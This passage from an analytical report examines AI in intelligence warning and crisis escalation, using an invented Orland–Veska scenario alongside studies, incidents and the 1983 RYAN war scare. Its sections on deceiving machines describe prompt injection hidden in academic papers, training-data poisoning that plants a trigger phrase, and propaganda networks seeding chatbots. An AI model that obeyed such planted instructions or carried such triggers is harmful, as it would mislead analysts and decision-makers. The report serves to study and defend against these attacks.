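A language model can give several paragraphs of reasons for a one-word identification of a target. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Their judgements improved when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence.

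The participants were not officials, and the questions were not about intelligence, but a busy reader can easily mistake length for thoroughness. If the model had sent the president of Orland two pages about Veskan doctrine instead of one line, the warning would probably have seemed sounder, even with the same fourteen launchers as the only physical evidence.

### Sixteen senior officials and an AI finding

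The best evidence about people who advise or make decisions at the top of government comes from a British study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). Researchers working with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute carried it out for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff. They then ran an exercise for 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies.

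The exercise concerned a threat to the security of an election. The officials received assessments based on the invented but technically plausible output of a machine-learning classifier, and discussed what they would do. They examined this material much more closely than officials usually do other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with results from a model that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources they could understand. A minority wanted technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed previously.

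The officials generally trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to work out why. They thought its findings were a good reason to investigate, but not enough to justify high-stakes action. In the Orland case, they would probably have accepted "launchers have moved" as a reason to look again, but been reluctant to accept "Veska means to attack". This matches *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, which found newer models more reliable on material constraints than on political signalling. But Hughes and colleagues measured the officials' trust, not whether it was justified, and a machine can also be wrong about events.

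Officials who understood AI led the discussion, and those who did not were left out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide. Participants considered a technical expert in the room essential. In a real crisis, the minister who knows most about Veska could lose influence to the one who knows most about software.

Officials seem less cautious about human assessments than about machine ones. Hughes and colleagues explain that busy decision-makers trust the existing checks and are expected to take analysts' confidence ratings at face value. One interviewee argued that if a report requires skill or interpretation from its reader, "it has gone wrong". Yet interviews by Isaksen and McNaught showed that human ratings also have weaknesses. Officials who want to know how often a classifier has been wrong could reasonably ask the same about the analysts.

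The interviewees had mixed feelings about telling leaders how AI had contributed. Most thought a final report usually needed to say only that analysts had used it. One concern was that details about a particular tool could lead readers to give it too much weight and discard other sources. Hughes and colleagues describe a process in which analysts first reduce a model's many error statistics to its accuracy and its consistency, then combine these into a single rating. That rating helps determine the likelihood term and the confidence statement. This makes the report easier to read, but a minister who sees "moderate confidence" cannot tell whether the weak point is the model or the evidence.

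The exercise was limited to 16 people and one scenario, and no second group received the same findings from a human analyst. Hughes and colleagues also warn that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Officials are unlikely to let themselves look careless about AI in front of colleagues and researchers. The study is also more than two years old. They predicted that officials would ask for less assurance as AI became more familiar, so officials who now use it at work every day may already ask for less.

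A 2024 exercise by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gives some support to the British findings. Participants in a simulated crisis over Taiwan slowed down to question the advice they received from AI. AI can therefore delay decisions that people often expect it to speed up, because advisers may spend an hour arguing about where an assessment came from even if the system produced it in seconds. Orland's president would have time for that argument if Veska really was 48 hours from attacking, but would have little time for it if missiles were already in the air.

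### When people trust too much and when too little

In these studies, members of the public followed algorithms too readily, while senior officials hesitated to act on one. Much of the difference probably comes from who the participants were and what they had to do.

| Study | Participants | Were they real decision-makers? | Task | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 407 officers and officials, plus the public | Officials, mostly at about colonel's rank | Judge invented operations | Numbers made readers more cautious, though not in every scenario |
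| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | No | Identify targets with advice | People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, compared with 702 members of the public | No, future officers | Identify targets with advice | Cadets showed less bias |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Members of the public | No | Judge a language model's answers | Longer explanations raised trust |
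| Hughes and colleagues | 16 senior officials | Yes, in an invented scenario | Discuss action on an AI finding | Officials wanted corroboration |

A person identifying a target alone loses nothing by changing the answer. The British officials were discussing a grave decision in front of their peers, who would notice if they accepted the machine's finding too easily. They also had no answer of their own to give up. What people say in a meeting about trusting AI may not reliably predict what they would do alone at night.

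Over-trust seems most likely when a system has usually been right, checking it takes effort, and the reader knows only a little about AI. Under-trust seems more likely when the system is new or opaque, or makes a claim about causes. Hughes and colleagues suggest that publicity about another AI system's failure could also make leaders dismiss a sound result. The same leader could under-trust a system at first and over-trust it later. The president of Orland might distrust the software for its first few months, come to rely on it after a run of correct but easy detections, and trust it most when the first hard case arrives.

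None of these studies compared decisions made with and without a deadline, so the effect of time pressure is largely inferred. Kahn and colleagues argue that the need for speed could push officers to delegate too much. They cite reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used the Maven system to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. The Vincennes crew, however, rejected a correct result under pressure. A plausible explanation for both cases is that a deadline leaves no time to check, so people act on what they already believed about the machine or the enemy.

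Sometimes leaders decide how to treat machine confidence long before a crisis. Kahn and colleagues write that the use of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to judge each target were probably wrong. If they are right, whoever set the threshold had already made the most important judgement about the machine's confidence.

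A label can make readers more careful, at least at first. The British officials knew their material came from AI and questioned it closely, which is what Whitworth hoped NGA's "machine-generated" frame would encourage. But Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a label describing how capable the system is would have a different effect from one that only discloses a machine's involvement. If a frame appears on every product, readers may also stop noticing it after a few hundred. Neither study tested NGA's label, so this is a guess.

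Explanations pose a harder problem, because the officials wanted them and the public trusted them too much. An explanation helps if it gives the reader something to check, such as the time of the satellite pass or the text of an intercepted order. A fluent paragraph about why Veska might attack gives the reader much less to check, and a language model can write one for almost any conclusion. The risk of too much trust is greatest when the president asks the duty officer whether the warning is sound and the officer asks the same software. The reply will look like corroboration but contain no new evidence.

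## How can an opponent deceive a machine assessment?

If Veska's generals know that Orland relies on software for warning, they can plan to deceive it. They might hide an attack by keeping launchers out of sight or making their movement look routine. They might also fake an attack to frighten Orland into a concession or draw its forces to the wrong coast. Flooding the system with small alerts would take less effort and could keep Orland's analysts busy all night checking empty garages. Veska could also discredit the software by provoking an embarrassing, well-publicised false alarm, after which Orland's president might ignore a correct warning.

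Orland cannot guard against all of these deceptions with one adjustment. If engineers lower the score at which the software raises an alarm, it will detect more half-hidden launchers but also flag more dummies. Raising the score has the opposite effect.

### How confidence can rise with error

A deceiver chooses the software's input, so a false object can score higher than a real one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their image classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, with a score of 57.7%. They then altered the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, calculated to cause a mistake. The classifier labelled the new picture "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%.

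Cruder methods can have the same effect. The clearest launcher in the Orland example had a raw number of 4.2 and a score of 0.93. Suppose Veska builds a dummy with an exaggerated outline and parks it in the open without a camouflage net, which raises the raw number to 6.2. If the numbers for "fuel lorry" and "crane" stay the same, the score becomes

492.7 ÷ (492.7 + 3.3 + 1.6) ≈ 0.99.

An analyst who opens the highest-scoring images first will look at the dummy before the real launcher.

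Language models can go wrong in a similar way when forged reports agree. Honest witnesses to a real event tend to disagree about times and numbers, but a forger can make every account match. If the software treats agreement as corroboration, it may express the most confidence in the story that Veska wrote. Repeating the question would not expose the problem, because every answer would draw on the same forged reports.

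### Decoys and altered appearances

Armies built dummies long before anyone used software to look for them, and dummies still work. In 2022, The Washington Post reported that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of Ukraine's American-made rocket launchers. To make a good dummy, the builder has to know what the other side's sensors record, such as shape, heat or radar reflection. The dummy also has to fit its surroundings. A launcher with no tyre tracks, crew or fuel lorries nearby looks odd to anyone who studies the site for long.

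Tricks like the panda picture require more knowledge. The attacker needs the model itself or a similar one to practise on, since a picture that fools one model sometimes fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues also controlled every pixel, which Veska could not do by painting a vehicle, because a satellite would photograph it through haze and from an unpredictable angle. An analyst who opened the image would probably see through such a trick at once, whereas a good dummy can fool the analyst as well.

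### Corrupted training and reference data

An attacker can also try to influence what a model learns. If enough training images of launchers with a certain marking were labelled "lorry", the model might go on identifying launchers with that marking as lorries for years. But the attacker has to know which data the developer will use and plant the material before training starts. The attacker usually has no way to check afterwards whether it worked.

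*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, which investigates influence operations, cites an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Alan Turing Institute and the British government's AI Security Institute and published in October 2025. Adding 250 malicious documents to the training data was enough to make a language model with 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. Making a model produce false but plausible claims about Veska's launchers is a different task, and the study does not show that so few documents would be enough for it.

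Reference data, the records that software compares new observations against, may be easier to corrupt. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, and public websites collect the broadcasts. In June 2021, those websites falsely showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Whoever faked the tracks needed to understand only the public broadcasting system, but live webcams exposed the deception by showing both ships in port at Odesa.

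### The Pravda network

An opponent can reach open sources more easily than an agency's training data, because anyone can publish on the web. A language model may learn false material in training, or a search tool may fetch it in response to a question. DFRLab points out that a developer can block a website from searches, but removing what a model has learned requires expensive retraining.

Researchers have studied this route mainly through the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. It had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles that year. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder reported that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood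 the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, members of the American Sunlight Project argue that the network may be trying to make chatbots repeat Russian propaganda, which they call "LLM grooming".

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories, and the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%.

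Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each, from locations in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda websites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

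All 34 citations of Pravda came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, topics with little reliable information. They argue that successful grooming would have affected answers on a wider range of topics.

Their lower figure looks more trustworthy than NewsGuard's as an estimate of how often chatbots endorse these claims. Their inference about the cause is weaker, because a propagandist gains most from publishing on a topic that nobody else covers. They acknowledge that someone can create such a data void artificially. Ten of their 13 questions were narrow, and these gave the network its best chance of being cited. The chatbots cited it in about 11% of the 320 answers to those questions.

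ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that almost a fifth of the chatbot answers it collected cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Such sources are a broader category than the Pravda network, and ISD says the available data cannot show whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

The explanation based on data voids is hardly reassuring for the president of Orland, because a crisis creates them. In the first hour after an explosion at a Veskan port, the only detailed account online may be Veska's. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. The attacker needs to guess what Orland's software will search for, then publish before reliable reporters do. The advantage may last only a few hours, but that could be long enough in a crisis.

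There is less evidence about training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion items a month. DFRLab predicts that the material will "almost certainly skew" future answers about Russian foreign policy, but it could not test this because the open model it used had finished training before most of the articles existed.

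Its other results show that this route is unpredictable. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. The archive captured articles from a Chinese-linked network as empty pages because of how the sites load their text. Developers can also filter what they collect. *TildeOpen LLM* reports excluding the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions.

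### Fabricated media in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and fabricated material circulated almost from the start. In one video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat found that someone had used AI to change the words in footage of an older press conference. Hundreds of thousands of people watched the video, and several Indian news outlets reported the admission as real.

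Machines also made mistakes about genuine footage. Agence France-Presse reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, identified an old video of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. It also described a burning building in Nepal as "likely" showing Pakistan's response to Indian strikes. These errors arose when people posted misleading clips and others asked Grok what they showed, without anyone having to attack the chatbot itself.

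On the public record, none of this appears to have changed either government's military decisions. The fakes spread among the public and journalists, while the two armies had their own radar and reconnaissance. But a language model that reads the news for an intelligence agency would have received the false admission from several outlets at once, and could have counted each outlet as a separate source.

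### Hostile text

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it analyses as one stream of text. If a document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Engineers call this prompt injection. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 academic papers telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review. Some of the instructions were in white or tiny type that a human reader would not notice.

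Veska could try the same thing in a newspaper article or a document that it expects Orland to intercept. It would need to know that a model reads such material and roughly what Orland has asked the model to do, but it would not need access to Orland's computers. Developers can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by training models to ignore instructions in documents and by scanning for hidden text. An agency can also restrict what the model can do, so that one hostile document spoils a summary but cannot alter other files. If an analyst or an automatic scan finds the planted text, it is evidence that somebody tried to deceive the system.

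### Intrusion into the system itself

Volz, Pager and Barnes reported in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (November 2026) that hackers had broken into an open-source analysis system used by the CIA and ODNI. The system looks for intelligence in public and commercial material, which can include social media posts and satellite imagery. Their sources said the breach had not put classified material at risk. *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (Associated Press, 2026) added that it was unclear what information the hackers had compromised.

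None of the published accounts mentions altered data, so the case is evidence of spying rather than deception, but spying can help an opponent plan a deception. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress as saying that an intruder who sees what analysts search for learns their priorities and blind spots. An opponent with that knowledge would know which topics to fill with false material and which movements nobody was watching. Bernstein also said that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

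The risk is greater if a language model summarises the material. Aspen Institute (2024) describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that uses a language model to summarise open sources and answer analysts' questions. No public report identifies OSIRIS as the system the hackers entered.

It is still uncertain who was responsible for the breach. US officials told The New York Times in December that hackers linked to China were probably behind this and other recent intrusions, according to the Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. China denies it. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* cites a report by the news site Nextgov that the hackers are believed to have used ARTEX, a program that automates attacks with a language model. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, but Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*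 notes that the alert did not connect ARTEX to the breaches of government agencies.

In some ARTEX attacks, intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI alert. An intrusion could therefore begin and succeed within Orland's 48 hours. Changing an assessment without anyone noticing would probably take longer. The intruder would have to learn how data moves through the system and which records to change, and keep the changes consistent with copies held elsewhere. If Orland discovered the intrusion, it would also have warning that something was about to happen.

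### Conditioning and October 1973

Veska might be able to deceive Orland without touching the software or its data. It could mobilise every few months, send everyone home each time, and wait until Orland stopped reacting. This is conditioning, which means repeating harmless activity until the other side discounts its own warnings.

Egypt deceived Israel in the months before the war of October 1973 by repeatedly calling up reservists and moving troops to the Suez Canal for exercises, then releasing them. In May, Israel responded to signs of an attack with a partial and expensive mobilisation, but no attack came. President Sadat later claimed that he had never meant to fight in May and had wanted to provoke the mobilisation, although some historians think he postponed a planned attack. Either way, the episode strengthened the position of Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence,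 who had thought war unlikely and had been right.

In late September, Egyptian forces massed again under cover of a large exercise. Egypt announced that it was releasing some reservists, and its soldiers on the canal made a show of relaxing. Zeira's service kept rating war as improbable until the last day. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

The exercises deceived Israeli intelligence partly through repetition and partly because they gave analysts an innocent explanation that fitted what they already believed. They thought Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could neutralise Israel's air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Some evidence did not fit an exercise, above all the hurried evacuation of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria in the last two days before the war.

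### Would a machine be easier to condition?

If a program estimates the chance of attack from Veska's past mobilisations, Veska can lower the program's base rate by mobilising repeatedly without attacking. Under the rule of thumb 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of harmless mobilisations, the estimate is 33% after one, 14% after five and under 5% after twenty. The calculation is correct if the mobilisations are all alike, but Veska will try to make them look alike even when they are not. Software that detects departures from a baseline has a related weakness if engineers keep updating the baseline. Veska could move its launchers slightly closer to the border in each exercise, so that no single exercise looked unusual.

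A program with fixed settings would be harder to condition than a person. Repeated false alarms can tire analysts or make them worry about their reputations, but they would not weaken the program's next warning. The program could also compare the latest exercise with all the earlier ones in more detail than an analyst could, and might detect that this time the field hospitals had moved too. The weak point would then be the people who receive the warnings. After twenty false alarms, someone in Orland would probably ask the engineers to make the program less sensitive.

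An analyst can ask why Veska keeps holding exercises, or remember 1973. A language model can also bring up 1973, but this may not change its forecast. In Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real one, yet still failed to predict the escalation that followed. No public experiment seems to have conditioned analysts and models with the same series of exercises. The best guess for now is that a model that keeps learning from recent routine is easier to condition than a good analyst, while a fixed model is harder to condition but no better protected from the people who adjust it.

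### Does AI favour the deceiver?

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help deceivers more than it helps those trying to see through them. He was responding to the fear that AI will find every mobile missile and make a disarming first strike possible. To do that, the software would have to find missiles that an enemy with its own AI is trying to hide. The enemy could use its AI to plan a deception in which decoys, movements and radio messages all support the same false story. In an earlier article, Geist and Marjory Blumenthal called AI systems used this way "fog-of-war machines".

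If Geist is right, this would strengthen deterrence, because no state could be confident of destroying all its rival's missiles. But it would make warning less reliable, because the concealment that protects Veska's launchers from a first strike would also prevent Orland from seeing that they were staying in their garages.

Lieber and Press make the opposing case in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). States now have more sensors on more kinds of platform, which watch for longer and detect more kinds of signal, so hiding has become harder. A simple calculation shows the strength of the argument. Suppose a dummy launcher has a 60% chance of passing as real in a photograph, 50% on radar, 30% on a heat sensor and 20% when someone listens for its radio traffic. If these chances are independent, it passes all four tests with a probability of

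0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018,

or less than 2%.

The chances of fooling each sensor are not fully independent, because an engineer who knows about all four will design the dummy to fool them all. If every sensor feeds one database, an intruder can also falsify the four results together. Hiding a launcher is easier than faking one, since a tunnel conceals it from the camera, the radar and the heat sensor at once. Extra sensors should therefore help Orland more against false launchers than against hidden ones. They would do less to reveal Veska's intentions. In 1973, Israel could see the Egyptian army but misjudged whether it would attack.

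### When a third party wants a war

The deceiver may be a third party. Another state might hope to weaken both Orland and Veska, and an armed group might want to draw one into a fight with the other. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison.

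States have also passed on false warnings. In May 1967, Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria and found no sign of them, but Egypt kept moving its army into Sinai, and war broke out in June. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow wanted a war, believed its own report or only hoped to rally its allies. The case shows that a false report can set off a crisis, and that disproving the report may not stop the crisis once armies are moving.

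If both rivals' software reads the same news sites, a third party could alarm both capitals with one forged order or speech, without building a dummy army. Veska's satellites would then detect Orland's real precautions, and this genuine evidence would replace the forgery as grounds for alarm. However, the third party must know what each side already fears, and it usually has less access to secret channels than the rivals do.

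The rivals can also share information with each other, which is the main limit on this kind of deception. Veska knows whether the order is forged, but it would deny a genuine order too, so Orland needs some way to check. In 2008, the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, tracked down India's foreign minister, who told her that he had not made the call.

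## How can AI-driven moves be misread by the other side?

Two governments can frighten each other even when nobody has forged anything. Suppose Orland's software advises the air force to move its bombers off their main base so that a single Veskan strike could not destroy them all. Veska's generals see the bombers moving during a dispute and have to decide why. Political scientists have studied this problem since the early Cold War, but they nearly always assumed that one person chose the move and another interpreted it.

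### Signals, indices and commitment

The distinction between signals and indices comes from Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A diplomatic note is a signal. Its meaning depends on shared understandings, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. A private conversation between two generals that the other side overhears is an index, but observers trust it only while they believe it wasn't staged. Likewise, once Orland learns that Veska counts its bombers, it can move them for show.

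AI weakens the index in another way. A general's decision to disperse the bombers is evidence of what the general fears or plans. But if a program recommends dispersal because a number passed a threshold, and a tired officer approves it, the movement is mostly evidence of where the threshold was set. Veska could learn very little from it about the intentions of a president who took no part in the decision.

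In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a government can gain by giving up some of its choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Nuclear threats are harder to believe, because carrying one out against a nuclear rival would be suicidal. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where both might slip.

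James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways to make a signal costly. A government sinks costs when it pays up front whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it creates a cost that it will pay only if it backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters will remember. A simple version of the reasoning shows when Orland should believe Veska. Let v be the value of the strait to Veska and p the chance that Orland gives way. If Veska is unwilling to fight, its expected gain from bluffing is

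p × v − m, if it sinks a cost of m, or

p × v − (1 − p) × a, if backing down later would cost it a.

The signal is convincing when a bluffer would expect to end up worse off by sending it. With v = 10 and p = 0.5, the loss from mobilising must exceed 5, or the loss from backing down must exceed 10. In Fearon's fuller model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but the risk of war is greater because they can no longer back down without a large loss.

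Automation can lower these costs. If Veska can send unmanned boats into the strait at a cost of 2, when a crewed fleet would cost 6, it is more able to bluff, and Orland has less reason to treat the boats as evidence of resolve. If software prompted the deployment, Veska may not have meant it as a signal at all, and Orland would be trying to judge Veska's resolve from a move that didn't reflect it.

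### People and machines on each side

AI can prompt a person to make a decision, it can carry out an action itself, or it can interpret what the other side has done. The table simplifies these roles to four pairings, with a guess at the main danger in each.

| Who makes the move | Who interprets it | Main danger | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | Each sees hostility in the other's precautions | They share customs and can ask each other |
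| A person | A machine | The software records the movement and misses a gesture of restraint | It can compare the move with every earlier exercise |
| A machine | A person | The person looks for a political purpose that nobody had | The person may suspect a malfunction and wait |
| A machine | A machine | Each treats the other's automatic response as new evidence | Almost nothing, unless someone has built in a pause |

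People have sometimes given each other the benefit of the doubt. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber, but he did not treat it as the start of an attack.

A human gesture can be hard to recognise from sensor data alone. In June 2025, after American strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at a US air base in Qatar. Iran had given warning, nobody died, and officials in Washington took the attack as a sign that Iran wanted to stop. Software that classifies events from radar and satellite data would have logged a missile attack on an American base. A language model might well have recognised the gesture if someone had given it the diplomatic messages.

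A person interpreting a machine's action may mistake a fault for a deliberate move. Two machines could react to each other before anyone notices the fault. In Payne's simulated crises, a model whose opponent escalated by accident was shown only the action, with no sign that it was unintended. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a real example of fast interaction between machines, automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of share value within minutes. Prices soon recovered, partly because a futures exchange had paused trading for a few seconds. Orland and Veska have no equivalent authority that could pause a crisis between them.

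In a real crisis, each government knows only about its own use of AI. Veska's generals can't see whether a program or a minister sent the bombers away, and Orland may prefer to keep that secret. In the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan exercise, participants slowed down to question an AI adviser. Carnegie (2024) suggested that such advice could have even greater effects if the United States knew that its adversaries had similar technology. An experiment described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives some reason to doubt this. In early 2023, players with at least ten years of national security experience took part in crisis games that randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. Their sense of escalation risk does not seem to have depended much on which side had more AI.

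### How a precaution becomes evidence of attack

Suppose that Orland and Veska each start the week with a 5% estimate that the other will attack, and that neither has any such plan. Both use programs that revise the estimate by the standard rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this move if the rival plans to attack ÷ chance of this move if it does not).

Each program has learned from past crises that states planning an attack make moves of this kind 90% of the time, and that other states make them 30% of the time. Each new move therefore triples the program's odds that the other side is planning an attack.

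On Monday, Veska takes fourteen launchers out for an exercise, and Orland's estimate of the chance of attack rises to 14%. That is still "very unlikely" in the American vocabulary, but it is enough to justify a precaution. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage with Orland's bombers at one base and 40 with them dispersed, and that dispersal itself involves a loss equivalent to 5 units. The expected loss is 0.14 × 100 = 14 if the bombers stay and 5 + 0.14 × 40 = 10.6 if they disperse. The program recommends dispersal, and the duty officer sees no reason to object.

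Veska's program now detects that the bombers have left. An air force about to attack would also disperse its bombers, because it would expect retaliation, so the program raises its own estimate of the likelihood of an attack and recommends a precaution in turn.

| Step | Move | Who sees it | Their new estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veska takes launchers out for an exercise | Orland | 14% |
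| 2 | Orland disperses its bombers | Veska | 14% |
| 3 | Veska hides the launchers in woodland | Orland | 32% |
| 4 | Orland arms the bombers | Veska | 32% |
| 5 | Veska prepares the missiles for firing | Orland | 59% |
| 6 | Orland calls up reservists | Veska | 59% |

After six steps, both presidents have been warned that an attack is "likely". Every detection behind the warnings is correct, and neither government wanted a war when the week began.

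The mistake is in the 30% figure, which describes how often peaceful states make such moves in general. Orland has just dispersed its bombers, and a frightened Veska would respond by hiding its launchers perhaps 90% of the time, compared with 95% if it planned an attack. The odds should therefore rise by a factor of only 1.06. With that correction, steps 3 and 5 would lift Orland's estimate from 14% to about 15%.

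A program can make the correction only if it has data on what Orland did and when Veska noticed. Intelligence services traditionally study foreign forces and leave their own side's movements to the military staff, so the records of those movements may be in a different system under different secrecy rules. A human analyst has the same gap but might hear about the bombers in casual conversation.

The corrected estimate of 15% can also be too low. Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side considers striking because it thinks the other is about to. If Veska's cabinet believes its own 59%, it may decide to attack first, which would make Orland's inflated warning come true. The program's cost calculation also left this out, because it used the same chance of attack with or without dispersal. If dispersal raises that chance from 14% to 32%, its expected cost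 becomes 5 + 0.32 × 40 = 17.8, which is worse than leaving the bombers alone.

Dispersal can still be a good idea in some crises. Bombers spread over ten airfields are harder to destroy, so Orland's president would feel less pressure to use them early, and a Veskan general who understood this might be reassured. Flying the bombers away unarmed also looks less like an attack than loading them with missiles first. But a program that scores options only by how well they protect the bombers would not rank the unarmed flight higher for being less alarming.

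### RYAN and the autumn of 1983

The Soviet Union built a warning system with several of these faults. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered them to work with military intelligence to find the signs in time. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what is publicly known about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and from East German files opened after 1990.

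Moscow sent its stations lists of indicators. Officers in London had to count the lit windows and parked cars at the Ministry of Defence at night. They also had to watch for mass slaughter of cattle, unusual contacts between the government and church leaders or bankers, and a rise in the price paid to blood donors. British donors are not paid, so there was no price to rise. A count of lit windows is useful only to someone who knows how many are lit on an ordinary night.

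RYAN also had a computer model, described in a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House. The US government declassified the review in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength, and fixed American power at 100. Soviet officials reportedly thought their country would be safe from a surprise attack at a score of 60 or more, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The score measured relative strength, so turning it into a likelihood of attack required the belief that the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead.

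The programme's managers already believed that the United States was aggressive, and Schwartz and Horowitz, citing the 1990 review, note that the Soviets fed the programme selective data that tended to confirm this view. According to Gordievsky, officers in London were more sceptical than their superiors, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them and an officer who found nothing might seem lazy. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. A modern language model given such reports would have no way to detect that the officers who wrote them did not believe them.

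The tension peaked in the autumn of 1983. On 26 September, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault because the system showed so few missiles and ground radars had not detected any. The article says he reported a malfunction, while Schwartz and Horowitz say he decided not to pass the warning on. In both accounts, he compared the machine's output with what an American attack would probably look like.

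In November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and documents released in 2021 indicate that crews loaded nuclear bombs onto some aircraft. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, learned of unusual activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response. This is similar to stopping after step 3 in the Orland example. The 1990 review judged his decision lucky, because he had not known how serious the Soviet alert was.

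Experts still disagree about how close this came to war. A US intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The 1990 review rejected that conclusion and argued that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYAN was still under construction in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. Sceptics also point out that the known Politburo records show no alarm about the exercise.

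The alert seems well established, but there is only weak evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering an attack, and no public source shows that the computer's score changed a particular decision. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the program's bias contributed to the scare, which is plausible but a little stronger than the record supports. RYAN is better evidence that a warning system can reinforce its owners' fears than that a computer nearly started a war.

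### A wargame and three experiments on professionals

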